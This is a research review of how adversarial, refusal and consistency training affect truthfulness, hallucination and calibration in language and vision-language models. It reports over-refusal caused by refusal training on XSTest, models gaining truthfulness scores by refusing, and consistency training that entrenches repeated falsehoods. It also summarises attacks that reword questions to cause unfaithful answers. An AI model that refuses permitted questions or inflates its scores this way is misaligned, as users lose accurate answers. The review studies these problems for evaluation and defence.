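| Gemma 2B, ARC-Challenge | 41.5% | 52.2% | 37.1% |
| Phi-3-Mini, MMLU | 69.4% | 65.3% | 67.2% |
| Phi-3-Mini, ARC-Challenge | 50.5% | 44.6% | 45.2% |

Adding attacks to the training lowered both of Gemma's scores and slightly raised both of Phi-3-Mini's. The fine-tuning itself seems to have lowered Phi-3-Mini's scores. Robustness improved only when training included attacks.

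Adding perturbations to refusal training appears to slightly reduce Llama-3-8B's accuracy on MMLU. Sheshadri and colleagues measured 63.9% without perturbations and 61.3% with them. Both figures are averages over three runs, and the gap is nearly three times its standard error.

Training on ordinary prompts has a much larger effect on wrongful refusals. After one round of ASD, Llama answered 75.6% of XSTest prompts if training included ordinary prompts and none if it didn't. With fixed refusals as the target, the figures were 40.4% and 1.2%. These methods therefore depend on a separate term for ordinary prompts to keep the model useful, and that term is also the most likely to determine whether the model keeps its factual knowledge.

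### How refusals can raise a truthfulness score

If a test counts a refusal as truthful, a model can improve its score by refusing more often. Let *a* be the share of a model's answers that are true and *r* the share of questions it refuses, and suppose it refuses at random. Its score is

$$r+(1-r)\,a=a+r(1-a)$$

A model that answers 100 questions and gets 60 right scores 60%. If it then refuses 20 of them at random, it gives 48 true answers and 32 false ones, and its score rises to 68% because refusals count toward the score. It now gives 12 fewer correct answers, and its accuracy on the questions it answers is still 60%.

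These fine-tuning methods train a model to refuse when a request seems harmful, not when it is unsure of the answer. Refusals would be more useful if the model mostly refused questions it would otherwise get wrong. That would be a form of selective prediction, and it would show that the model could detect its own errors, though not that it had learned new facts.

The wrongful refusals on XSTest seem to depend on surface cues. The table shows how often three versions of Qwen2.5-14B refused harmless prompts, with 25 prompts in each category.

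| Category | Original | DAT | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with another, harmful meaning | 8% | 20% | 68% |
| Figurative language | 4% | 28% | 64% |
| Definitions | 0% | 76% | 92% |
| Historical events | 0% | 56% | 44% |

The questions in the last two categories are close to ordinary factual ones. The original model refused none of them, so adversarial training made the model less informative about facts it had previously discussed.

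A refusal can also contain a false statement. Akhondzadeh and colleagues describe a reply in which the ASD model called terminating a Python process inappropriate and then gave the correct commands for doing so. A grader who checked only the commands would mark this reply as correct. ASD-trained Qwen refused 169 of the 250 XSTest prompts indirectly and one flatly, while the DAT version refused 11 indirectly and 112 flatly. A truthfulness test might therefore score the two models very differently, depending on how it counts indirect refusals. Reporting the shares of correct answers, false answers and refusals separately would avoid much of this problem.

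### Training on altered ordinary prompts

Training can also target ordinary prompts, where a good reply depends on accurate content. In *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write similar summaries of an article and a perturbed copy of it. The perturbations were synonyms, paraphrases, and typing errors combined with deleted words.

They argue that comparing whole summaries can hide an important error. A summary may stay almost the same while one number, cause or conclusion changes. Their method, S²R², splits both outputs into segments, matches them by meaning and measures how far each segment has drifted. If there are *n* segments with drifts *d*₁ to *dₙ*, and *d̄* is their average, the loss is

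$$\bar d+\frac{\log\big(e^{\beta d_1}+\dots+e^{\beta d_n}\big)}{\beta}$$

The first part of the loss is the average drift across segments, and the second approximates the largest drift. If nine of ten segments don't change and the tenth has a drift of 0.8, the average is only 0.08. With β = 10, the second part is about 0.80, so the one segment that changed dominates the loss.

This loss rewards agreement between the two versions, whether or not they are correct. A separate term, ordinary log loss on a reference summary, provides the signal for correctness. Li and colleagues also penalise large changes to the model's attention weights, which control how much it draws on each part of the text.

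They compared S²R² with SMART, one of the embedding-perturbation methods that others have used on text classifiers. ROUGE-L measures word overlap with the reference summary. The other two measures compare a model's summaries of the original and perturbed articles, and 0 means no difference.

| Model, data and perturbation | Method | Relative change in ROUGE-L | Difference in meaning | Difference in wording |
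|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, news articles, average | SMART | 0.65% | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| BART, news articles, average | S²R² | 0.26% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| T5, medical papers, typing errors | SMART | 5.1% | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| T5, medical papers, typing errors | S²R² | 32.3% | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Mistral 7B, medical papers, average | SMART | 12.4% | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B, medical papers, average | S²R² | 7.5% | 0.55 | 0.46 |

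The paper reports an average ROUGE-L change of 0.12% for S²R² with BART, an 81% improvement over SMART. This appears to be an average of signed changes, so a fall under one perturbation cancels rises under others. Averaging the sizes of the changes regardless of sign gives 0.26%, a 60% improvement.

Summaries that changed less did not always have smaller changes in ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the reference. With T5, S²R² made the summaries much more stable, but ROUGE-L changed far more than with SMART. Li and colleagues suggest that the lower ROUGE scores on medical papers may partly reflect valid paraphrasing, although that is hard to reconcile with how little the wording changed. With Mistral, the summaries changed more under S²R², but ROUGE-L changed less.

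None of these measures checks the summaries against the facts in the article. A summary with the wrong dose, for example, may lose only one word of overlap.

Training with irrelevant retrieved passages links robustness and factual accuracy more closely. Many systems search a collection of documents before answering a question, and the search sometimes returns a passage about the wrong person or event. A developer can add such passages to training questions while keeping the correct answer as the target:

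$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(q,c,y)}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid q,c)\big]$$

Here *q* is the question, *c* the retrieved passage and *y* the correct answer. A wrong answer has a high loss even if the model gives it consistently, so the model can't reach a low loss through consistency alone. The training data also need relevant passages, because a model trained only on irrelevant ones can reduce its loss by ignoring every passage. A good evaluation would measure accuracy with relevant passages, with irrelevant ones and with none, since a gain with irrelevant passages could hide a drop in accuracy with relevant ones.

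### Robust image encoders and hallucination

In a vision-language model such as LLaVA, an image encoder, often a version of CLIP, turns a picture into embeddings, and a language model uses these to write an answer. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) replaced only LLaVA's encoder, so any difference in the answers comes from the encoder.

They compared two ways of making CLIP robust, both using images from ImageNet. The older method, TeCoA, applies log loss to attacked images, with the ImageNet class names as the possible answers. Their own method, FARE, uses no labels. It keeps the embedding of an attacked image *z* close to the original encoder's embedding of the clean image *x*:

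$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \|\phi(z)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2\Big]$$

Here ϕ is the new encoder and ϕ₀ is the original. Like the DAT term for ordinary prompts, this loss is meant to preserve the model's existing behavior.

POPE tests for object hallucination with questions about whether a particular object is in a picture. The table compares average POPE scores on clean images with accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about images. The attack on VQAv2 can change each pixel by up to 4/255.

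| Encoder in LLaVA | Training limit | POPE, clean | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | None | 84.5 | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 2/255 | 80.8 | 71.7% | 23.0% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 76.3 | 68.3% | 30.5% |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 75.9 | 66.9% | 21.8% |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 72.2 | 63.2% | 31.7% |

Every robust encoder lowered the POPE score on clean images, and a larger perturbation limit in training lowered it further with both methods. Under attack, the robust encoders did much better than the original model, which got essentially every question wrong. Image classifiers show a similar tradeoff between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack, but here it affects the model's statements about the world.

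A lower POPE score doesn't always mean more hallucination. The score is F1, which combines two kinds of error:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

*TP* counts the present objects that the model reports, *FP* counts the absent objects it reports, and *FN* counts the present objects it misses. Suppose a test has 50 questions about present objects and 50 about absent ones. A model that reports 45 of the present objects and 10 of the absent ones scores 86. Another that reports 35 present objects and no absent ones scores 82, although it never hallucinates. The robust encoders may therefore have lost points partly by missing objects that were there.

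The training data seem to explain some of the damage. TeCoA with the smaller perturbation limit raised CLIP's accuracy on clean ImageNet images from 74.9% to 80.2%, but lowered its average on 13 other datasets from 73.1% to 60.0%. FARE lowered that average only to 67.0%. TeCoA trained CLIP to separate the ImageNet classes and apparently distorted embeddings that LLaVA uses for other tasks.

Schlarmann and colleagues also tested attacks designed to make LLaVA output a chosen sentence, such as a false warning about the stock market. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, these attacks succeeded in all 150 tests with the original encoder and in none with the FARE or TeCoA encoders trained at that limit. But a model that doesn't output the attacker's sentence can still describe the image wrongly. With a TeCoA encoder, LLaVA described an attacked picture of a horse in the snow as a black dog.

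### A larger encoder and more data

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) suspected that brief fine-tuning on ImageNet was causing much of the damage. They trained a new CLIP encoder, ΔCLIP, adversarially from the start on web-scale data, then trained LLaVA on top of it. In some versions, they also adversarially perturbed the images during this second stage, so the language model had to answer correctly about the perturbed images.

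| Encoder and LLaVA training | POPE, clean | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, attacked at 4/255 | VQAv2, attacked at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 85.9 | 71.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.0 | 61.8% | 31.3% | 22.4% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 77.8 | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% |
| ΔCLIP, standard LLaVA training | 84.8 | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
| ΔCLIP, LLaVA attacks at 4/255 | 84.2 | 73.8% | 64.9% | 43.9% |
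| ΔCLIP, LLaVA attacks at 8/255 | 83.0 | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

For the original CLIP, the POPE score comes from a higher-resolution version of the encoder than the VQAv2 scores do.

ΔCLIP almost eliminated the POPE penalty and roughly doubled accuracy under attack compared with FARE. It also produced better descriptions when an attacker tried to make the model output a chosen sentence. At 4/255, this attack failed against all the robust models, so its success rate doesn't distinguish them, but a score for how well captions matched the image was 121 with ΔCLIP, 80 with FARE and 65 with TeCoA.

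ΔCLIP has several other advantages over the original CLIP, so these results don't show that adversarial training no longer lowers performance. ΔCLIP is a larger network, trained with an extra captioning loss on a different and larger dataset that mixed web captions with machine-written ones. The comparison lacks an encoder with the same size, data and losses but no adversarial training. Such an encoder might have scored well above the original CLIP on POPE, in which case adversarial training would still have lowered performance substantially, and better data and a larger network would have offset the drop.

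The last three rows of the table give a cleaner estimate of the second stage's effect, since all three models start with ΔCLIP. Attacking the images while training LLaVA lowered the POPE score by 0.6 points at the smaller limit and 1.8 at the larger one. Clean VQAv2 accuracy fell by 1.0 and 5.3 points, while accuracy under the stronger attack rose by 2.8 and 11.3 points. The second stage also depended on a robust starting point, because the same procedure with the original CLIP produced a model that failed completely.

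### Calibration of robust vision-language models

The main POPE comparisons in both papers use only clean images, and neither paper measures calibration. The VQAv2 results show that robust encoders lead to more correct answers under attack, but not whether the model has lower confidence in the answers it still gets wrong.

FARE does come with a theoretical result that bears on confidence. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its embedding with the embedding ψ(*t*) of each possible caption *t*, using cosine similarity. Schlarmann and colleagues prove a limit on how much fine-tuning can change that similarity, which implies

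$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_0(x),\psi(t))\big|\le\frac{2}{\|\phi_0(x)\|_2}\,\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|_2$$

If fine-tuning leaves the embeddings of clean images exactly as they were, the similarities don't change, and neither do CLIP's answers or confidence. The new encoder would have the same calibration on clean images as the original.

In practice, fine-tuning does change the embeddings, and small changes can affect confidence. CLIP divides the similarities by a temperature before the softmax. With a temperature of 0.01, two captions whose similarities differ by 0.01 have probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. If fine-tuning halves that difference, the probabilities become 0.62 and 0.38. The top caption is the same, but its probability is 11 percentage points lower, so calibration on clean images could change.

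Researchers could use POPE to test the calibration of the full vision-language model. Each question has a known yes-or-no answer, so they could record the probability the model assigns to "yes" and compute ECE and AUROC for each encoder, on clean and attacked images.

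## Are answers that survive rephrasing more likely to be true?

A language model's answer is more likely to be true if it stays the same when the question is rephrased. Models tend to change their answers when they are guessing, so consistency is some evidence of knowledge. But training a model to be consistent doesn't necessarily make its answers truer, because the model can learn to repeat the same guess without learning whether it is right.

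### An example with 100 questions

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each in several wordings. It reliably answers 70 correctly, repeats a common falsehood on 15, and guesses on the other 15, getting a third of those right.

| What the model does | Questions | Correct answers | Same answer to every wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | 70 | 70 | Yes |
| Repeats a common falsehood | 15 | 0 | Yes |
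| Guesses | 15 | 5 | No |

Overall accuracy is 75%. It is 82% among the 85 stable answers and only 33% among the 15 unstable ones. Rewording a question is therefore a useful check, although it misses 15 of the 25 errors.

Now suppose a developer trains the model to give the same answer to every wording of a question, without training it on which answers are right. The model can do this by repeating one guess per question. Accuracy stays at 75%, but all 100 answers are now stable, so stability no longer helps a user find the errors, and its AUROC falls from 0.67 to 0.5.

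Calibration can get worse too. Suppose the model's confidence is the share of its tries that give the same answer, and each guess is a choice between three equally likely options. Before training, confidence is 1 for the stable answers and 1/3 for the guesses, and the ECE is 0.15. Training raises confidence to 1 for every answer, and the ECE rises to 0.25.

### Semantic entropy

The best-known method for using inconsistency to find errors comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. It asks a model the same question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. Another language model sorts the answers into groups, putting two answers together if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer to a question about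 the capital of France. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups:

$$\text{SE}(x)=-\sum_{c}P(c\mid x)\,\log P(c\mid x)$$

Here *c* is a group of answers with the same meaning and *P*(*c*|*x*) is its total probability. A simpler version replaces *P*(*c*|*x*) with the share of the ten answers in each group. For example, a model might be asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. If it gives the correct answer, KRAS G12C, six times and KRAS G12D four times, semantic entropy is 0.67. If all ten answers agree, it is zero.

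Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, web searches and arithmetic. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.79 at telling right answers from wrong ones. Entropy computed over exact wordings scored 0.69, and asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.70. Inconsistency in meaning is therefore a fairly good sign of error, at least for these models.

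The method is meant to catch arbitrary wrong answers, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. They say it doesn't help when a model repeats a falsehood it learned from its training data or lies consistently.

### Errors that a model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied these repeated falsehoods. They took a model's most probable answer to each question and sampled 15 more. If the first answer was wrong and all 16 meant the same thing, they counted it as a self-consistent error. They then tested how well several methods separated correct answers from self-consistent errors and from other errors. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models and two sets of questions.

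| Method | Errors that vary between tries | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probes on two models' activations | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy couldn't detect self-consistent errors, because their entropy is close to zero by definition and correct answers can't have much lower entropy. The probe results are more informative, because a probe doesn't need the answers to disagree. It is a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether an answer is right. Probes still did worse on self-consistent errors, which suggests that these errors also look like knowledge in the model's activations.

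Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between tries, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more. If this pattern holds, checking for consistency becomes less useful as models improve. Suppose a better model knows the answer to 82 of the 100 questions, repeats the same 15 falsehoods and guesses on only 3, getting one right. Its accuracy is 83%, but 15 of its 17 errors are now self-consistent, compared with 15 of 25 before. The study tested models from 2024 with 1 to 72 billion parameters, so current models may behave differently.

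A second model can help because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This is why adding a probe on another model's activations improved error detection. The low overlap also suggests that agreement between two models is better evidence of truth than one model's agreement with itself, although models trained on similar data may share some misconceptions.

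### Do more consistent forecasters make better forecasts?

Consistency would be especially useful for judging forecasts, since nobody can check them against the facts until later. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether it predicts accuracy. They gave language models sets of related questions and checked whether the probabilities obeyed ten logical rules. Two wordings of one question should get the same probability, for instance, and an event and its negation should have probabilities that add up to 1. Another rule concerns conditional probabilities:

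$$F(P)\,F(Q\mid P)=F(P\text{ and }Q)$$

where *F* is the model's forecast. A model that gives a bill a 50% chance of passing, and a 40% chance of surviving in court if it passes, should give a 20% chance of both.

They measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts, and counted a check as failed if the violation was at least as large as giving an event a 50% chance and its negation a 60% chance. By that standard, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 56% of the paraphrase checks on questions from forecasting websites.

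The table shows the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score across forecasters. A higher Brier score means worse forecasts, so a positive correlation means the more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Check | Questions from forecasting websites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
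| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Paraphrase consistency was a much weaker guide than consistency about conditional probabilities, perhaps partly because a forecaster can more easily achieve it without knowing anything. For example, a forecaster that always answers 50% passes the paraphrase and negation checks perfectly.

These correlations come from a small number of forecasters, and better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The paraphrase check therefore predicted Brier scores about as well as MMLU did on one dataset and less well on the other. Paleka and colleagues also cite Raj and colleagues, who had found little or no correlation between paraphrase consistency and accuracy on TruthfulQA, where repeated falsehoods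 should be most frequent.

Paleka and colleagues then tried to improve forecasts by making them consistent. Their system asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusted the answers until they obeyed a chosen rule. For example, if two wordings of a question got 50% and 60%, both forecasts became about 55%. This made the forecasts more consistent with the chosen rule, but it didn't reliably improve accuracy or consistency with the other rules, even though more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

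### How often does rewording change whether an answer is right?

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on repeated answers to one wording of each question. Changing the wording is a stricter test. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, gave four models seven wordings of each question and sampled five answers to each wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than repeated answers to one wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% and 6.6%. A model that looks stable when a question is repeated can therefore still change its answer when the question is rephrased.

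They also tested about 20 models on each of six benchmarks, typically with seven to ten wordings per question. The median model got 55% of TruthfulQA questions right in some wordings and wrong in others. That share was 37% on MMLU, and 20% to 24% on two maths tests and a test of software tool use. It was only 6% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but most models got most of those questions wrong in every wording, so the low figure doesn't show that they were reliable.

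Average accuracy hides these differences. Let *A* be the share of a question's wordings that a model answers correctly. The chances of being right on all of *k* randomly chosen wordings, and on at least one of them, are

$$\text{Reliable@}k=\mathbb{E}\big[A^k\big]\qquad \text{Access@}k=\mathbb{E}\big[1-(1-A)^k\big]$$

where the average is over questions. Suppose one model always gets the same 60% of questions right, and another gets every question right in 60% of wordings. Both have 60% accuracy. With five wordings, the first is right every time on 60% of questions and the second on only 8%. But the second is right at least once on 99% of questions, and the first still on 60%.

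Real models show a milder version of this. LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B have almost the same average accuracy across wordings on MMLU. The share of questions answered correctly in all five wordings is 10.0 percentage points higher for LLaMA-3, while the share answered correctly in at least one wording is 9.3 points higher for LLaMA-3.1. LLaMA-3 is therefore more dependable, but a randomly chosen answer from it is about as likely to be true as one from LLaMA-3.1.

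The strongest current models also score lower when they have to be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four closely related variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to answer every variant in a family correctly on repeated tries, they averaged 86%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%.

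A stricter requirement inevitably lowers scores somewhat, since four independent tries, each with a 97% chance of success, would all succeed only 89% of the time. Models also fail more often on these questions than on easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues built the families around questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, so the results are weaker evidence about factual questions in text.

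### Rewordings chosen to cause errors

An attacker can search for the wording that makes a model answer worst. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, gave models a document and a question about it, and reworded only the question. In their most effective attack on GPT-5-mini, one language model proposed rewordings, another checked that the meaning was the same, and a third scored how badly each reply departed from the document. The attack kept the rewording with the worst score. The table shows the share of GPT-5-mini's answers that were faithful to the document.

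| Test | Original question | Reworded question |
|---|---|---|
| FaithEval (deliberately false documents) | 72% | 22% |
| FailSafeQA (financial documents) | 94% | 72% |
| ANAH-v2 (people, places and events) | 100% | 76% |

The largest drop, 50 percentage points on FaithEval, is the hardest to interpret because the test's documents deliberately contradict common knowledge, so an answer that ignores the document may well be true. The drops of 22 and 24 points on the other tests are better evidence that rewording can make answers less accurate. Even on those tests, an unfaithful answer isn't always a false statement. Across successful attacks of this kind on the commercial models, about 23% of the failures included a refusal, a hedge or a claim that the document lacked the information. Faulty reasoning was more common, at 29%.

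These figures describe the worst wording an attack could find, not what an ordinary user would see. Sharma and colleagues tested mainly small, fast models, with about 100 questions per test. They left open whether larger reasoning models have the same weakness.

### Stated confidence changes too

A user can also ask a model how confident it is. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether small prompt changes affect the number it gives. One attack is a version of TextFooler that targets the words that most affect the stated confidence. Others add typos, swap neighbouring words or append a few words about uncertainty to the model's instructions.

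Obadinma and Zhu tested attacks mostly on Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, with further tests on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, using questions from medical exams, TruthfulQA and a test of multi-step reasoning. The attacks lowered average stated confidence by up to 30%. They also changed answers, including, in the worst case, every answer that had been correct. Most defences were ineffective or made the problem worse.

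The attacks search for inputs that lower confidence, so the drop in confidence alone doesn't show whether calibration got worse. Many correct answers also changed, so accuracy could have fallen more than confidence. Either way, a user who sees one confidence figure for one wording can't tell how much the figure depends on that wording.

### Training for consistency alone

*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) shows what can happen when training rewards only consistency. The experiment used MedGemma-4B to answer yes-or-no questions about medical images such as chest X-rays. In one case, the model gave "yes" a probability above 99.9% when asked "Is there pleural effusion?", but only 35% when the question was rephrased as "Is pleural fluid present?"

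They first trained the model to give both wordings of a question the same probabilities, using the loss

$$L_{\text{consistency}}=\tfrac12\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')+\mathrm{KL}(p'\,\|\,p)\big]$$

where *p* and *p*′ are the model's probabilities for the two wordings. The model learned to answer "Yes" to everything. This made it almost perfectly consistent, but its accuracy fell to chance.

They then added log loss on the right answer for both wordings. The share of 158 questions on which rewording changed the answer fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, while accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, or three questions. On a second dataset, the share of changed answers fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%. With the right answers included in training, the model became much more consistent, but accuracy changed only slightly, falling on one dataset and rising on the other.

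The first dataset also shows how stability can become less useful for finding errors. Assuming each question had one paraphrase, the answer changed on 23 questions before training and 7 afterwards, while the number of errors rose from 25 to 28. Changed answers could therefore have flagged up to 23 of the 25 errors before training, but at most 7 of the 28 afterwards, leaving at least 21 errors that were stable under rephrasing.

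### Why consistency training sometimes improves accuracy

In other experiments, consistency also improved more reliably than accuracy. In *RoParQ* (2025), fine-tuning on paraphrased questions made every tested model more consistent on general knowledge. On maths questions, Llama-3.1-8B became more consistent but slightly less accurate.

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) had better results with models that search for documents before they answer. Part of the inconsistency came from the search. On TriviaQA, two wordings of a question shared only about a third of their retrieved documents. Answer consistency, as judged by a language model, was 78% when each wording had its own search and 89% when every wording used the same documents.

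The training method samples several answers to each of *n* paraphrases and rewards each answer for resembling the answers to the other paraphrases. With *g* answers per paraphrase, the reward for answer *j* to paraphrase *i* is

$$r_{ij}=\frac{1}{(n-1)g}\sum_{u\neq i}\sum_{m=1}^{g}\text{sim}(o_{ij},\,o_{um})$$

where *o* is an answer and "sim" measures the overlap in wording. For questions with short answers, the model also got a reward for being right, so the rise in accuracy there could come from that second reward. For questions with long answers, the training used no right answers at all. Consistency still rose, and accuracy stayed the same or improved.

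A reward for agreement favours whichever answer the model already gives most often, so it can improve accuracy when that answer is right. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and two wrong answers 30% each. If only identical answers count as similar, the right answer earns an average reward of 0.4 and each wrong one 0.3, so training should make the right answer more frequent. If the answer given 40% of the time is a common falsehood, the same training will make the falsehood more frequent. In the 100-question example, accuracy stayed at 75% because the model's guesses did not favour the right answer. The effect on a real model depends on how often its most common answer is true.

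Including the right answer in training avoids this problem. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) does this by pairing difficult paraphrases with correct answers. Its strictest score gives credit for a question only if the model answers every paraphrase correctly, whereas a plain consistency score would also reward the model for repeating an error.

### Calibration after consistency training

Pinneri and Louizos found that paraphrase training can improve the calibration of an overconfident guard model and worsen that of a well-calibrated one. The training also made the guard models more accurate on their test set, although it used no ground-truth labels. Pinneri and Louizos suggest that stable internal representations lead to more reliable probabilities, but the mixed calibration results mean that stability isn't enough to ensure good calibration.

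The effect on calibration probably also depends on whether the training makes probabilities or sampled answers consistent. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on a certain kind of question, and gives its answer a probability of 0.6 however the question is worded. A loss that compares probabilities, like the one for MedGemma, is already zero, so it doesn't push the model to change. A reward for agreement between sampled answers does, because if there are only two possible answers, two samples agree just 52% of the time. The model can raise that to 100% by always giving the same answer to a given question. Its accuracy may still be about 60%, but its confidence would be close to 100%.

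## Can training for stability make a model ignore changes that matter?

Training for stability can make a model ignore changes that matter if the training covers changes that should alter the answer. Image classifiers trained to resist large perturbations often keep labeling a picture of the digit 3 as a 3 after someone has changed it into a 5. Language models trained to resist mistaken objections often start rejecting correct ones too. Common tests miss both problems because they only include changes that the model should ignore.

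### When the image changes class and the answer doesn't

An ordinary adversarial example changes a model's answer without changing the correct answer. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) described invariance-based adversarial examples, which change the correct answer without changing the model's.

"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" describes an image classifier that can also run backwards. Its output contains the logits, which determine the class, and a much longer list of numbers that play no part in the decision. The researchers combined the logits from one image with the unused numbers from another and ran the network backwards to get a new image. It looked like the second image, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities for all thousand ImageNet classes as the first. An ordinary 152-layer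 network had the same weakness.

These networks had standard training, so adversarial training isn't the only cause of the problem. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute it partly to log loss, which doesn't reward a network for using more of the image than it needs to predict the label.

They put no limit on how much an image could change, whereas *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) looked for invariance-based examples within the limits used for adversarial training. It used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, because this was the only image dataset on which networks had become robust to large perturbations. For each digit, the attack found the most similar image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the original. One of the researchers also altered 50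 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5.

The table shows how often networks agreed with people's new labels after successful automated attacks. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Allowed change | Standard network | Network built to resist this kind of change |
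|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, by any amount | 80% | 38% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | 33% | 0% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | 51% | 8% |

The samples are small. At a limit of 0.3, for example, the attack changed people's labels for only 21 of 100 images. But every robust network did worse than the standard one, and networks trained with larger perturbation limits agreed with people less often.

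Tramèr and colleagues also tested a certified network, proven to classify at least 87% of test images correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On 100 images from the automated attack, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-altered images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. People had kept the original label for the same shares of images, 63% and 12%, so the network seems to have been right mainly when the digit hadn't changed. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label is still right after any allowed change.

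### Why a limit on size ignores meaning

A perturbation limit restricts the size of a change, but size may not show whether the change affects the correct answer. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then made another copy of the original with imperceptible random noise of the same total size. A classifier that correctly labels the original and keeps its answer under every change of that size will mislabel the pineapple as a goldfinch.

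For an image *x*, they define the smallest change that gives it a different right answer:

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\delta\| : x+\delta \text{ belongs to a different class from } x\}$$

Training with a limit above ε\*(*x*), the size of the smallest change that alters the correct label of image *x*, teaches the network a wrong answer for some altered images. A lower limit leaves out larger changes that may be harmless. A single limit can separate harmless changes from meaningful ones only if all the harmless ones are smaller. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure for which this is true is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone who had one could correctly label each image by its nearest labelled neighbour.

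Ordinary test accuracy can fail to reveal the problem because few test images resemble these altered digits. Adding small rotations and shifts to adversarial training made networks agree with people more often, but those trained with large perturbation limits still did worse than a standard network.

Text classifiers face a similar tradeoff. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) defines "fickleness" as changing an answer when the meaning stays the same and "obstinacy" as keeping it when the meaning changes. It proposes training against both. An obstinate classifier might still label a film review positive after someone inserts "not" before "recommend".

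### When a user disagrees

In conversation, a user's objection may be right or wrong. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A user corrects all 20 errors but also disputes 20 of the correct answers, proposing a wrong answer each time. A model that always switches to the user's answer gains 20 correct answers and loses 20, so it ends with 80, and a model that never switches does no better. A model that accepts only the valid corrections gets all 100 right.

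In general, suppose the user makes *G* good objections and *B* bad ones, and the model accepts a share *c* of the good ones and *k* of the bad ones. The number of correct answers at the end is

$$80+cG-kB$$

The table also includes a fairly discerning model, which accepts 80% of good objections and 20% of bad ones.

| Objections | Always yields | Never yields | Fairly discerning | Perfectly discerning |
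|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 good, 20 bad | 80 | 80 | 92 | 100 |
| 20 good, 5 bad | 95 | 80 | 95 | 100 |
| 5 good, 45 bad | 40 | 80 | 75 | 85 |

Resisting objections is useful when most of them are wrong. In the last row, the model that never yields even does better than the fairly discerning one. A test made up entirely of bad objections always favours the model that never yields.

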